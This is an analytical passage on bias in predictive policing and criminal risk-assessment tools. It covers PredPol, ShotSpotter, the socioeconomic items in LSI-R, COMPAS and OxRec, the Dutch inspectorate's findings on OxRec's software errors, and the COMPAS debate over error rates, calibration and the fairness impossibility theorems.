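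In ten jurisdictions, the software predicted crime on blocks with public housing nearly every day. At one complex in Jacksonville, Texas, it predicted 3,276 assaults over 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there in that time, four of them for assault or domestic violence. PredPol said the police department had set up too many shifts, which produced repeat predictions. Extra police contact can put public housing tenants' homes at risk, because some cities, including Elgin, Illinois, have ordinances under which even a guest's minor offence can lead to eviction. Elgin's deputy police chief called the predictions "policing bias-by-proxy", and his department stopped using them.

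PredPol's chief executive replied that some areas got more boxes because their residents reported more crime. The Markup could not test this, because it could not check whether the predicted crimes occurred. Its figures therefore show that the software disproportionately recommended patrols in poor or minority areas, but not that it overstated crime there.

The reporters did not find a strong link between predictions and arrests in the ten departments where they could compare the two. One likely reason is that many officers ignored the software. In Plainfield, New Jersey, officers responded to less than 2% of predictions, according to records that may be incomplete. The police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, never passed the predictions on to individual officers.

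The market for software that directs patrols has outlasted the PredPol brand. The company, by then called Geolitica, planned to close at the end of 2023, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023). SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, hired its engineers. Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas* (2023) quotes a WIRED report that SoundThinking was also acquiring Geolitica's patents and customers. SoundThinking has its own patrol software, ResourceRouter, and SoundThinking (2025) reported that its customer base more than doubled in 2024.

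### Prediction compared with ordinary hot-spot maps

A department that drops prediction software will probably still use its crime records to decide where to send patrols. Semsar and colleagues therefore compared PredPol's method with two ordinary hot-spot maps, one drawn from the past month of crime and the other from a year or more. They simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore, starting from real crime records, in eight settings that varied the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents reported crimes. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, and in half of the settings residents also reported 40% of crimes.

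All three methods could amplify bias. The table counts the settings in which each kind of inequality grew over the 300 days.

| Inequality that grew | PredPol | One-month map | Long-history map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police numbers across neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Police per crime, Black and white areas | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Share of police, Black and white areas | 4 | 2 | 2 |

PredPol amplified inequality fastest on most measures, although the racial gap in police share changed fastest under the one-month map. But PredPol started from a better position. Averaged over the whole period, it detected the most crime in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in police share in five. A city might therefore choose PredPol if it judged the methods after a few weeks, but not if it waited several years.

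The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the simulation included. With only aggravated assaults, the neighbourhoods that most often had a larger share of police than of crime were nearly all Black. With every type of crime, most of the neighbourhoods where PredPol sent too many officers were white, such as Canton and Mount Vernon. Even so, Black neighbourhoods received more police on average in most settings.

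These results probably understate some biases. The simulation treats Baltimore's records as a complete list of crimes, so it measures only the distortion that patrols add to them. It also assumes that residents everywhere are equally willing to report crime and that police presence doesn't deter crime.

### Effects on crime and arrests

In 2018, a team led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that the software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The team also devised a version that narrowed the gap but predicted crime less accurately. PredPol did not adopt that version, and its chief executive told The Markup that the change would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. The strength of that argument depends on whether extra patrols prevent robberies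 or mainly burden residents with traffic stops.

A randomised trial in Los Angeles gave PredPol some support. Human analysts chose the hot spots on some days and the software chose them on others, and PredPol's founders found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests. According to the trial's abstract, there were more arrests in the predicted places, but arrests were lower or unchanged after adjusting for the higher crime there. Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial did not examine where police would concentrate after using the software for a long time. The trial also compared the software with analysts who may have relied on much the same records.

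On 20 November 2019, the police in Jabri's study added two kinds of burglary to PredPol's inputs, and officers began to receive a new set of boxes. The system continued to generate the old set without sending it to them. This let Jabri compare boxes from the old set that officers were told to patrol before the change with similar ones that they did not receive afterwards.

Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or nearly 30%, and did not appear to move to neighbouring areas. The standard errors in Jabri's 2021 draft imply that the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 6 incidents.

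The effect on arrests differed by race for some offenses. Arrests for robbery and aggravated assault fell among white people but showed no clear change among Black people. If patrols had the same proportional effect on both groups, a difference this large across the boxes and the squares around them would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Traffic arrests of Black people appeared to rise, while those of white and Hispanic people showed no clear change. Jabri found no clear racial difference in arrests for burglary and vehicle theft. She had no record of where officers went, but calls about gunfire rose in the boxes, which suggests that patrols visited them.

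Her results also complicate the urn model, in which a visit can only add records. If patrols deter burglary, a patrolled square will have fewer recorded burglaries and drop in the ranking, so the loop corrects itself. Patrols have the opposite effect on records of traffic and drug offences, because more patrols uncover more of them. The jurisdiction Jabri studied did not use traffic incidents as an input. PredPol's chief executive said the company also advised customers to leave out drug offences, but The Markup counted nearly 9,600 drug predictions in Piscataway, New Jersey.

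### Gunshot detectors

Gunshot detectors such as ShotSpotter also direct police to places, but they respond to sounds instead of past records. Microphones on buildings and poles pick up a bang, software estimates its location from when the sound reached each sensor, and the company's reviewers decide whether to alert police. EFF, a digital rights group, has linked ShotSpotter to more than 100 US law enforcement agencies.

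The department determines who is exposed to false alerts when it chooses where to put the microphones. If residents of two districts set off equal numbers of fireworks but only one district has sensors, some of the fireworks there will bring officers who expect to meet someone with a gun. In the other district, police will come only if someone calls. Chicago installed ShotSpotter in the 12 police districts with the highest proportions of Black and Latino residents. Supporters say sensors belong where shootings are most common, and that an alert can bring help to a wounded person when nobody has called.

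The MacArthur Justice Center, a civil rights law firm, found that 89% of ShotSpotter alerts in Chicago led police to no evidence of a gun crime, according to Best of AI's *SoundThinking, Maker of ShotSpotter, Is Buying Parts of PredPol Creator Geolitica*. The city's inspector general similarly reported in 2021 that roughly 9% of about 50,000 alerts led to recorded evidence of a gun offence.

The company replies that someone may have fired a gun even when police find no evidence, since the shooter may have left and cartridge cases are easy to miss. It claims 97% accuracy, citing a review that it commissioned. But that figure depends on police departments reporting errors, and officers who find an empty street usually cannot tell whether an alert was wrong. Neither the 89% nor the 97% therefore establishes how accurate the alerts are. The Chicago figures do show how often armed officers arrived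 in residents' neighborhoods and found no evidence of a gun crime.

An alert can also become evidence against a defendant. Chicago prosecutors relied partly on ShotSpotter to charge Michael Williams with murder, and he spent almost a year in jail before they dropped the case in 2021. The city later settled with him, and SoundThinking issued a statement about the settlement in March 2026.

Alerts from gunshot sensors may also affect patrol forecasts. The police in Jabri's study included calls about gunfire among PredPol's inputs. If a department enters sensor alerts too, neighbourhoods with microphones will rank higher than equally violent ones without them. In neighbourhoods without microphones, a gunshot is recorded only if someone reports it or an officer hears it.

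## Income, housing and neighbourhood as risk factors

A defendant's neighbourhood can affect a case again after the arrest, because some risk assessment instruments include questions about it. Many also cover work, money or housing. A poor defendant can therefore get a worse score than a richer one with the same criminal record.

### What the forms ask

Many US courts and probation departments use the LSI-R, a 54-item inventory that officers complete from an interview and case files. The version of COMPAS that Wisconsin used had 137 questions. Federal pretrial officers use the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA), which has 11 scored items. The Dutch probation service adopted the 13-item Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool (OxRec) in 2018. The table shows the items on each form that cover a person's circumstances.

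| Instrument | Money | Work | Housing and telephone | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSI-R | Financial problems, reliance on social assistance | Unemployed now or often, ever fired | Unsatisfactory home, three or more moves in a year | High crime |
| COMPAS | Trouble paying bills | Has a job | Recent moves, regular address, telephone at home | Crime, gangs, drugs |
| PTRA | – | Unemployed | Does not own a home | – |
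| OxRec | Income | Has a job | – | Neighbourhood score |
| PSA | – | – | – | – |

Not every answer on the COMPAS form affects a risk score. The developer keeps the weights secret, but according to its guide for officers, the violence score includes a scale of work and education problems, and the pretrial score includes employment and residential stability. Many other answers go into separate scales for planning treatment.

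The PTRA's housing item adds a point for any defendant who neither owns nor is buying a home, so tenants get the same point as homeless defendants. The original Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool added 5 points out of a possible 82 if a defendant had no telephone, the same number it added for an active arrest warrant.

### Two men with the same record

Suppose two men have the same convictions and each scores 19 points on the LSI-R items that don't concern his present circumstances. One works in a warehouse and rents a flat in a quiet area. The other lost his job last year, gave up his flat and has since stayed with a series of friends.

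| LSI-R item | Man with a job and flat | Man with neither |
|---|---|---|
| All other items | 19 | 19 |
| Currently unemployed | 0 | 1 |
| Relies on social assistance | 0 | 1 |
| Unsatisfactory accommodation | 0 | 1 |
| Three or more address changes in a year | 0 | 1 |
| High-crime neighbourhood | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 19 | 24 |

Under the standard bands, 14 to 23 points is low to moderate risk and 24 to 33 is moderate, so the second man moves up a band. He may have to report to his probation officer more often, which increases the chance that he misses an appointment. Losing one job can account for all five extra points, because the LSI-R scores the consequences of the job loss separately.

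A court's bail decision can also raise a defendant's risk score later. If he cannot pay, he may lose his job while in jail and then get points for unemployment when an officer scores him for sentencing.

### OxRec's software faults

The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors, judges and prisons about suspects and convicted people. For each advisory report, its officers had to complete OxRec, a tool that estimates the probability that a person will reoffend within one or two years. They did so more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, according to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a January 2026 report by the Dutch justice inspectorate. For reoffending of any kind within two years, a probability below 30% is classed as low risk, 30% to 49% as medium and anything higher as high.

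Researchers at Oxford derived OxRec's weights from 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. In a test on 15,401 Dutch people, the tool greatly overestimated reoffending, so the developers scaled down everyone's result by the same factor but kept the Swedish weights. OxRec also ranked Dutch people by risk less accurately, with an AUC of 0.68 compared with 0.75 in Sweden. One possible reason is that 11 of the 13 items had new definitions. In Sweden, for example, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after one's children.

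The inspectorate found further errors in the probation service's own software, all dating from 2018. The program had swapped the formulas for people who had been in detention and people who had not, so it underestimated risk for the first group and overestimated it for the second. It also gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 when predicting general reoffending, which understated the risk of people who misused drugs. It treated detention of less than six months as no detention, but the swapped formulas cancelled out that mistake.

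Officers also had no way to record a severe mental illness such as psychosis, so the tool scored everyone as if they had none. To estimate the combined effect, the inspectorate ran about 2.9 million combinations of answers through the tool, both as designed and as the probation service used it.

| Risk band as used | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same as designed | 78.8% | 94.2% |
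| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The press statement *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) put the error at about a quarter of recommendations. The simulation gives 21% for general reoffending, as a share of possible answer combinations rather than of real people. Listing every combination makes rare traits as frequent as common ones. The original tool scored people by migration background, and the comparison also counts the Dutch decision to stop doing so as error.

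Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, told NL Times (*Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending*, 2026) that the inspectorate had overstated the problem. In his simulation of 100,000 people, the average difference in predicted risk was about 1%, and he said that no more than 3% of people in comparable groups have a severe mental illness. He is right that the mix of people matters, but the average difference can be small even when there are large errors in opposite directions. In the inspectorate's simulation, three-quarters of the predictions for general reoffending were too low, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and most of the rest were too high, by an average of 6.2. The errors therefore averaged about 5 points in size, but the net difference was only about 2.

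### OxRec's use of income and neighbourhood

Fixing these faults would not remove the concern about discrimination. The probation service had removed migration background because scoring it would have been direct discrimination. In 2020, the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could bring ethnicity back indirectly, since people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. The minister responsible replied that the score selected people by socio-economic status, not ethnicity.

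The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers neighbourhood score and income likely proxies for race or nationality. Its guidance permits their use only under strict conditions, including evidence that they substantially improve the tool and that no reasonable alternative exists. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that the probation service had not met these conditions and had never compared OxRec's accuracy with and without the two items. It concluded that using them was prohibited because they created an unjustified risk of discrimination. It did not measure whether they led to higher scores for people with a migration background.

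The probation service said that the neighbourhood score changed the predicted probability by only 0% to 2% on average. An effect this small weakens both the claim of serious harm and the case for keeping the score. It can still matter near a cut-off, since two percentage points would move someone from 49% to 51%, and so from medium to high risk.

### The government's reply and what followed

The probation service stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the inspectorate's findings became public. It had known of the preliminary findings since July 2025. In Struijs and Van Bruggen (2026), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, the state secretary for justice said the service had needed that time to prepare new working arrangements for its many officers.

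Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government's formal reply, accepted that the probation service should act on all the recommendations. The service had already corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025, and would check the rest of the software and investigate whether the income and neighbourhood items discriminated. The government wanted OxRec back in use after the repairs, arguing that it makes advice more efficient and consistent. Until then, officers would rely on their own structured assessments, checked by a colleague.

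Nobody knows how many people the errors affected. The ministry said it could not reconstruct what an officer would have advised with a correct score, let alone what a judge would have decided. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that the probation service's director, Jessica Westerik, could not rule out that some people had received longer sentences or left prison too early, but thought it very unlikely. In March, Van Bruggen (2026) told parliament that the government knew of no one who had demonstrably received an unjustly heavier punishment because of an algorithm, but this is weak reassurance because the government also says it cannot trace the effects.

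According to the Algorithm Register's public entry *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, last changed on 16 February 2026, the tool is "in development" and researchers are repeating the Dutch validation. The government promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026. In July 2026, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues were still examining in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* whether OxRec counts as AI under European law.

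### Starr's objection and the replies

In 2020 the Dutch minister defended OxRec by saying that it distinguished people by socio-economic status. The legal scholar Sonja Starr objects to using that distinction in sentencing. In *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (2014), she argues that a sentence should not be longer because the defendant is poor, even if poor people reoffend more often on average. If the two men in the LSI-R example had committed the same burglary, a judge who relied on the score could punish one more severely for being out of work.

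Starr draws on *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983), a US Supreme Court case about a man whose probation a court had revoked because he could not pay a fine. Georgia argued, among other things, that his poverty made him more likely to commit crimes. The Supreme Court answered that jailing him on that ground would be "little more than punishing a person for his poverty". Starr also objects that a risk score predicts what a person will do, not how much a longer sentence would change it. Prison may increase the risk that the judge wanted to reduce if it makes a man lose his home and his chance of a job.

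Defenders reply that these factors predict reoffending. Van Bruggen confirmed to parliament that income, education and living environment are associated with it, and agreed that ignoring such factors could make estimates less realistic. She said the probation service would remove an item only if it led to an unjustified distinction. If these factors predict reoffending, they are relevant, but Starr's objection applies even to accurate predictions. The evidence that they predict reoffending also comes largely from official records, which miss most crime.

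Officials need to know about unemployment and homelessness in order to help, and the LSI-R was designed partly to identify problems that treatment or support could address. This is a good reason to ask the questions, but not to add the answers to a total that also determines how strictly someone is supervised. An officer could record that a man has no home and refer him to a housing service without adding a point to his risk score. The LSI-R's successor, the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory, moves most of the money and housing questions out of its main risk score but keeps nine items on education and work.

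Defenders also point out that judges and probation officers consider these facts even without a score. In the Netherlands, where OxRec is paused, the officers' structured questionnaire still covers housing, finances and daily activities, so their advice can still reflect poverty. Starr responds that a judge may see hardship as a reason for leniency, whereas an instrument can count it only as added risk. The experiment described earlier, in which risk information made judges more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant, supports her concern.

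### How much accuracy the items add

Removing an item from a risk assessment tool loses only the information that the other items do not provide. If unemployed defendants also tend to be young and have long records, a tool that includes age and criminal record already captures part of what unemployment predicts.

Some US evidence suggests that risk tools can leave out questions about work and housing with little loss of accuracy. In *Assessing Pretrial Risk without a Defendant Interview* (2013), Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp found that a scale for Kentucky defendants predicted about as well without interview answers, including those on work and housing. The PSA also does without interview answers. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with a model that used only age and the number of previous convictions.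 The simple model was right for about 67% of defendants in a Florida county and COMPAS for about 65%. Their comparison shows that a tool can match COMPAS without asking about poverty, but it does not isolate what the poverty questions contribute.

Removing socioeconomic items from a risk assessment can make it less accurate. In the federal probation instrument that Skeem and Lowenkamp studied, items on matters such as work and drug use improved the predictions. Dropping its employment and education items, and changing nothing else, would narrow the gap between average Black and white scores only from about 1.1 points to 0.8.

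The result also depends on how developers remove an item. When they dropped migration background from the Dutch version of OxRec, they gave everyone 30.75% of that item's weight, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid criticised this shortcut. A model's weights depend on one another, so developers should re-estimate all of them after a change. Retraining can make predictions more accurate, but it can also shift some of the removed item's predictive effect to the remaining items. For example, the neighbourhood score might pick up part of the effect of migration background, and the weight on having a job might grow if income is removed.

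A proper test would be to retrain OxRec on Dutch cases, once with income and neighbourhood and once without, then compare the accuracy of the two versions and count how many people change risk band. The probation service has been collecting the necessary answers since 2018.

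## Unequal error rates and the conflict between fairness measures

A retrained OxRec might predict better overall and still make more mistakes about one ethnic group than another. Researchers disagree about how to judge such a difference, and much of the debate has been about COMPAS in one Florida county. Their studies mostly count people as having reoffended if police arrested them again, so "reoffended" means "rearrested" in the figures that follow.

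### ProPublica's test of COMPAS

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its reporters had obtained two years of scores from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they received scores for 18,610 people and kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial. They matched these people by name and date of birth to criminal records running to April 2016. In a sample of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong.

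COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The reporters treated both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending, because Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, wrote in its user guide that these scores interested supervision agencies more than low scores did. They then checked who had reoffended within two years, ignoring traffic tickets and arrests for missing court.

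| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had given low scores to white defendants far more often than to Black defendants. Its separate score for violence had a false positive rate of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants, and only about a fifth of the people it flagged went on to commit a violent offence.

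Critics thought the cut-off was too low. When the reporters counted only high scores as predictions, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white ones. The gap shrank in percentage points, but the rate for Black defendants went from about twice the rate for white defendants to about three times.

ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, even after adjusting for age, sex, criminal record, charge and later reoffending. The analysis did not adjust for work, money or housing, so poverty may explain part of this racial gap.

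### Northpointe's reply and a mistake in the data

Northpointe answered that ProPublica had used the wrong test. A judge who sees a score does not yet know whether the defendant will reoffend and needs to know how likely a defendant with that score is to do so. In ProPublica's own table, 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended, so a flag indicated roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this property predictive parity and finds that COMPAS had it at every proposed cut-off. She also describes work by Anthony Flores and colleagues, who found the scores well calibrated by race. ProPublica itself found that COMPAS ranked defendants about equally well within each race.

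In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found an error in ProPublica's data that both sides had missed. People scored after 1 April 2014 could not have had two full years of records when the reporters collected them. ProPublica rightly dropped those who had not reoffended but kept 998 who had, which raised the overall reoffending rate in the data from 36% to 45%.

The correction leaves ProPublica's main finding intact. The false positive rates do not change, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rates barely change. Northpointe's claim becomes a little weaker, because the share of flagged people who reoffended falls to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white ones, widening the gap from about four points to six. But by this measure, a flag overstated the risk of white defendants relative to Black ones, the opposite of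 the bias ProPublica alleged.

### How base rates drive the false positive rate

Chouldechova showed that ProPublica's finding follows largely from Northpointe's. Her argument links four quantities within one group: the base rate (*p*), the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR) and the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. These are the correct flags. Since they make up a share PPV of all flags, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives

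FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups, each of 1,000 people, have reoffending rates of 50% and 30%. In both, the tool flags 60% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and flagged | 300 | 180 |
| All flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
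| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The tool catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both. Yet a person in group A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B. Group A's higher base rate of reoffending leads to more flags, and therefore more wrong ones, spread over fewer non-reoffenders.

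Matching the false positive rates requires a trade-off. The tool could flag far fewer people in group A, but to reach a false positive rate of 17% with the same PPV, it would have to miss about 74% of the group's reoffenders instead of 40%. Chouldechova estimates that matching the rates this way in Broward County would have meant missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. Alternatively, a flag could indicate a different likelihood of reoffending in each group. If the tool flagged 60% of reoffenders and 28% of non-reoffenders in both groups, 68% of flagged people in group A would reoffend, but only 48% of those in group B.

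The formula also shows how much of the COMPAS gap comes from base rates of reoffending, which were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the uncorrected data. If only the base rates had differed, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. It was 1.9 times as high, and most of the remaining difference arose because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

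A difference in false positive rates becomes a difference in punishment when courts treat flagged people more harshly. If a flag added 30 days in jail, Black defendants in Broward who did not reoffend would serve on average 6.6 days more than white defendants who did not reoffend, because 45% of the Black group were flagged compared with 23% of the white group. Chouldechova did a fuller version of this calculation by applying Pennsylvania's sentencing ranges to the Broward data. Black defendants would have received longer average sentences than white defendants at every level of charge except the most serious, where there were too few cases to tell. The gap in false positive rates also persisted among people with few or no prior offences who were charged only with misdemeanours.

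### The impossibility results

Chouldechova's result applies to any tool that sorts people into two categories. If base rates differ between two groups, a tool with the same positive predictive value (PPV) in both cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in both. One exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly, since its false positive rate is zero in both groups.

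Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities. Unless the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly, no score can be calibrated within each group and also have the same average in both groups among people who will reoffend and the same average in both groups among people who will not.

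The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate *p*. Call the average score *x* among people who do not reoffend and *y* among people who do. Then *p* = (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*, which rearranges to

*x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*)

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the left side is too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, where the tool gives a score of 0% to everyone who will not reoffend and 100% to everyone who will. With base rates of 50% and 30%, and an average score of 60% for reoffenders in both groups, the average for non-reoffenders must be 40% in the first group and 17% in the second, as with the flags.

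Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can meet all three conditions even approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Their theorem covers any method of assigning risk, including a judge's estimate, so abandoning software would not remove the conflict. The theorem also applies to rich and poor defendants, or any other two groups whose base rates differ.

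### Which measure should matter

Courts therefore have to choose a fairness standard, and the serious candidates are equal error rates, calibration and a single risk threshold for everyone. Few people in this dispute want statistical parity, which would require tools to flag the same share of each group regardless of reoffending.

The case for equal error rates starts with defendants who would not reoffend if released. Jailing them before trial protects nobody, whatever their risk scores. If courts jail such defendants twice as often in one group as in another, then, as Kleinberg and colleagues describe the concern, those in the first group have done nothing to warrant their higher scores.

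A group's false positive rate depends on who else is in the group. In group A, the tool wrongly flags 200 of 500 non-reoffenders. Suppose police now arrest another 500 people from that group for trivial offences, and none of them is flagged or reoffends. The false positive rate drops from 40% to 20%, which looks like an improvement, even though the tool still wrongly flags the same 200 people and the police have arrested 500 more. Making the rates match also usually requires a different cut-off for each group, so two people with the same estimated risk can be treated differently because of their group, with one going home and the other staying in jail.

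Calibration requires only that a score match the actual risk of the defendants who receive it, whatever their race. If the same score meant a lower risk for Black defendants than for white ones, a judge aware of the difference would have a reason to interpret scores differently by race. Kleinberg and colleagues regard calibration as clearly crucial for this reason.

But a calibrated score can still be unfair, because it can hide differences between people. Imagine a poor district where 500 defendants have a 10% risk of reoffending and 500 have a 50% risk, and their records distinguish the two groups. A tool that looked only at the district would give all 1,000 a score of 30%. That score is perfectly calibrated, since 300 of them reoffend. But a court that detained everyone above 25% would jail 500 people whose risk was only 10%. Calibration to arrests also does not correct label bias.

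A single threshold applies to the decision rather than the score. If a county thinks a 50% risk of reoffending justifies detention, it should detain everyone above 50% and nobody below, whatever their race or income. Each defendant then faces the same rule, and his outcome doesn't depend on how many others in his group are above the line, as it can under a rule that equalizes error rates.

The best objection to using the same risk threshold for everyone is that detention harms some defendants more than others. A threshold is supposed to balance the harm that detention prevents against the harm it does. After a week in jail, a salaried man may lose some annual leave, while a warehouse worker may lose his job and then his flat. If the threshold is right for the first man, it is too low for the second. Poor defendants lose most when a common threshold ignores this difference.

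Applying one threshold also requires deciding which defendants count as alike. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) concluded from an experiment with human subjects that the comparison should consider age and sex but ignore race. In Broward County, about 61% of men with high scores reoffended, compared with 48% of women. Northpointe offered a version for women, but the county did not use it. Correcting scores for sex is therefore useful and, on this evidence, acceptable. If scores were miscalibrated by race, the same kind of correction would require using race, and the experiment is evidence against doing that.

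To avoid some of these choices, *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) recommends that reoffending tools report probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions when base rates differ, and that evaluators compare the AUC in each group. Reporting probabilities postpones the problem, since a judge must still decide whether to release or detain the defendant. Comparing AUCs can also miss serious bias. Adding two points to every Black defendant's score would leave the AUC among Black defendants unchanged, because AUC depends only on the order of scores within the group.

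For detention, the best of these rules for individuals is to apply a single threshold to a calibrated score that uses the relevant information available. But that rule does not determine where the threshold should be, and false positive rates are useful evidence for setting it. Moving the Broward cut-off from medium to high would have reduced the share of non-reoffenders flagged from 45% to 16% among Black defendants and from 23% to 5% among white defendants. Far fewer people of either race would have faced detention for an offence they were not going to commit, though more people who would reoffend would have gone free. The ratio between the Black and white rates would have grown, so a reformer who looked only at that ratio would have to oppose the change.

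How much each kind of error matters also depends on what a high score leads to. Chouldechova points out that some courts use scores to decide who gets help, as the federal probation instrument was meant to do. In that case, false negatives are the errors that harm defendants. If Broward County had used COMPAS to offer drug treatment, it would have most often overlooked white reoffenders, 48% of whom had low scores.

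### Accuracy across racial groups

Fairness measures describe how a tool's errors are distributed across groups, but a tool may also predict less accurately for one group. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six US pretrial instruments. Where the studies allowed a comparison, accuracy was generally similar across racial and ethnic groups. In three comparisons it was notably lower for defendants of colour, though the reviewers still rated it fair to good.

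Lowder, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Differences in the Predictive Accuracy of IRAS-PAT Assessments*, use a generous scale on which an AUC from 0.55 to 0.63 is fair and one from 0.64 to 0.70 is good. On a stricter scale, anything below 0.60 is failing and 0.60 to 0.69 is poor. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* argues that these tools have good accuracy even when racial groups differ, but readers who use the stricter scale could disagree based on the same figures.

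Lowder and colleagues studied Indiana's pretrial tool, whose seven items cover past arrests, jail stays, missed hearings, drug use, work and housing. Their first study, of 3,539 defendants in five counties, found that the scores predicted every outcome less well for Black defendants than for white ones. In the follow-up, of 6,919 defendants (1,408 of them Black) in 12 counties, the gap was smaller and appeared only for arrests, not for missed hearings. It largely remained after the researchers adjusted for defendants' charges, ages and other characteristics.

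They also looked for the items responsible and found that only unemployment differed by race in how strongly it predicted, particularly for arrests. Unemployment, a measure of economic position, therefore carried different information about Black and white defendants, even though the tool gave both the same points for it.

Hamilton (2021), in *Investigating Algorithmic Risk and Race*, tested the PSA's new-arrest score in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, and across Kentucky. In Cook County, 82% of the 36,298 released defendants were Black, while in Kentucky 83% of about 161,000 were white. She grouped the scores into low (1 or 2), medium (3 or 4) and high (5 or 6), and counted only high scores as predictions of arrest.

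| | Cook County, white | Cook County, Black | Kentucky, white | Kentucky, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 13.2% | 19.9% | 10.7% | 11.1% |
| Reoffended, low score | 8.6% | 14.2% | 6.2% | 5.3% |
| Reoffended, medium score | 16.1% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 11.9% |
| Reoffended, high score | 23.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% | 21.0% |
| False positive rate | 8.0% | 11.5% | 8.7% | 14.4% |
| AUC | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

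The same tool understated Black defendants' recorded risk in Cook County and slightly overstated their risk in Kentucky. In Cook County, Black defendants with low scores reoffended much more often than white defendants with low scores, and the tool ranked Black defendants by risk only slightly better than chance. In Kentucky, it ranked both races about equally well. The Kentucky difference is about one percentage point, which is statistically significant because the sample is large.

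Unequal base rates cannot explain the unequal error rates in Kentucky either. Black and white defendants reoffended at almost the same rate, and high scores predicted reoffending almost equally well for both. Even so, 14.4% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had high scores, compared with 8.7% of white ones. The PSA gave high scores to a larger share of Black defendants, both among those who reoffended and among those who did not. Equal base rates make it possible for a tool to satisfy every fairness measure but do not guarantee it. Youth may partly explain the higher scores, since the PSA gives points for it and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants in US criminal data tend to be younger than white ones.

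Hamilton's accuracy figures cover only people whom judges released, and those release decisions may have differed by race or place. Chicago's policing may also have raised the number of Black defendants who were rearrested. Even so, a tool that passes a test in one state may fail it in another.

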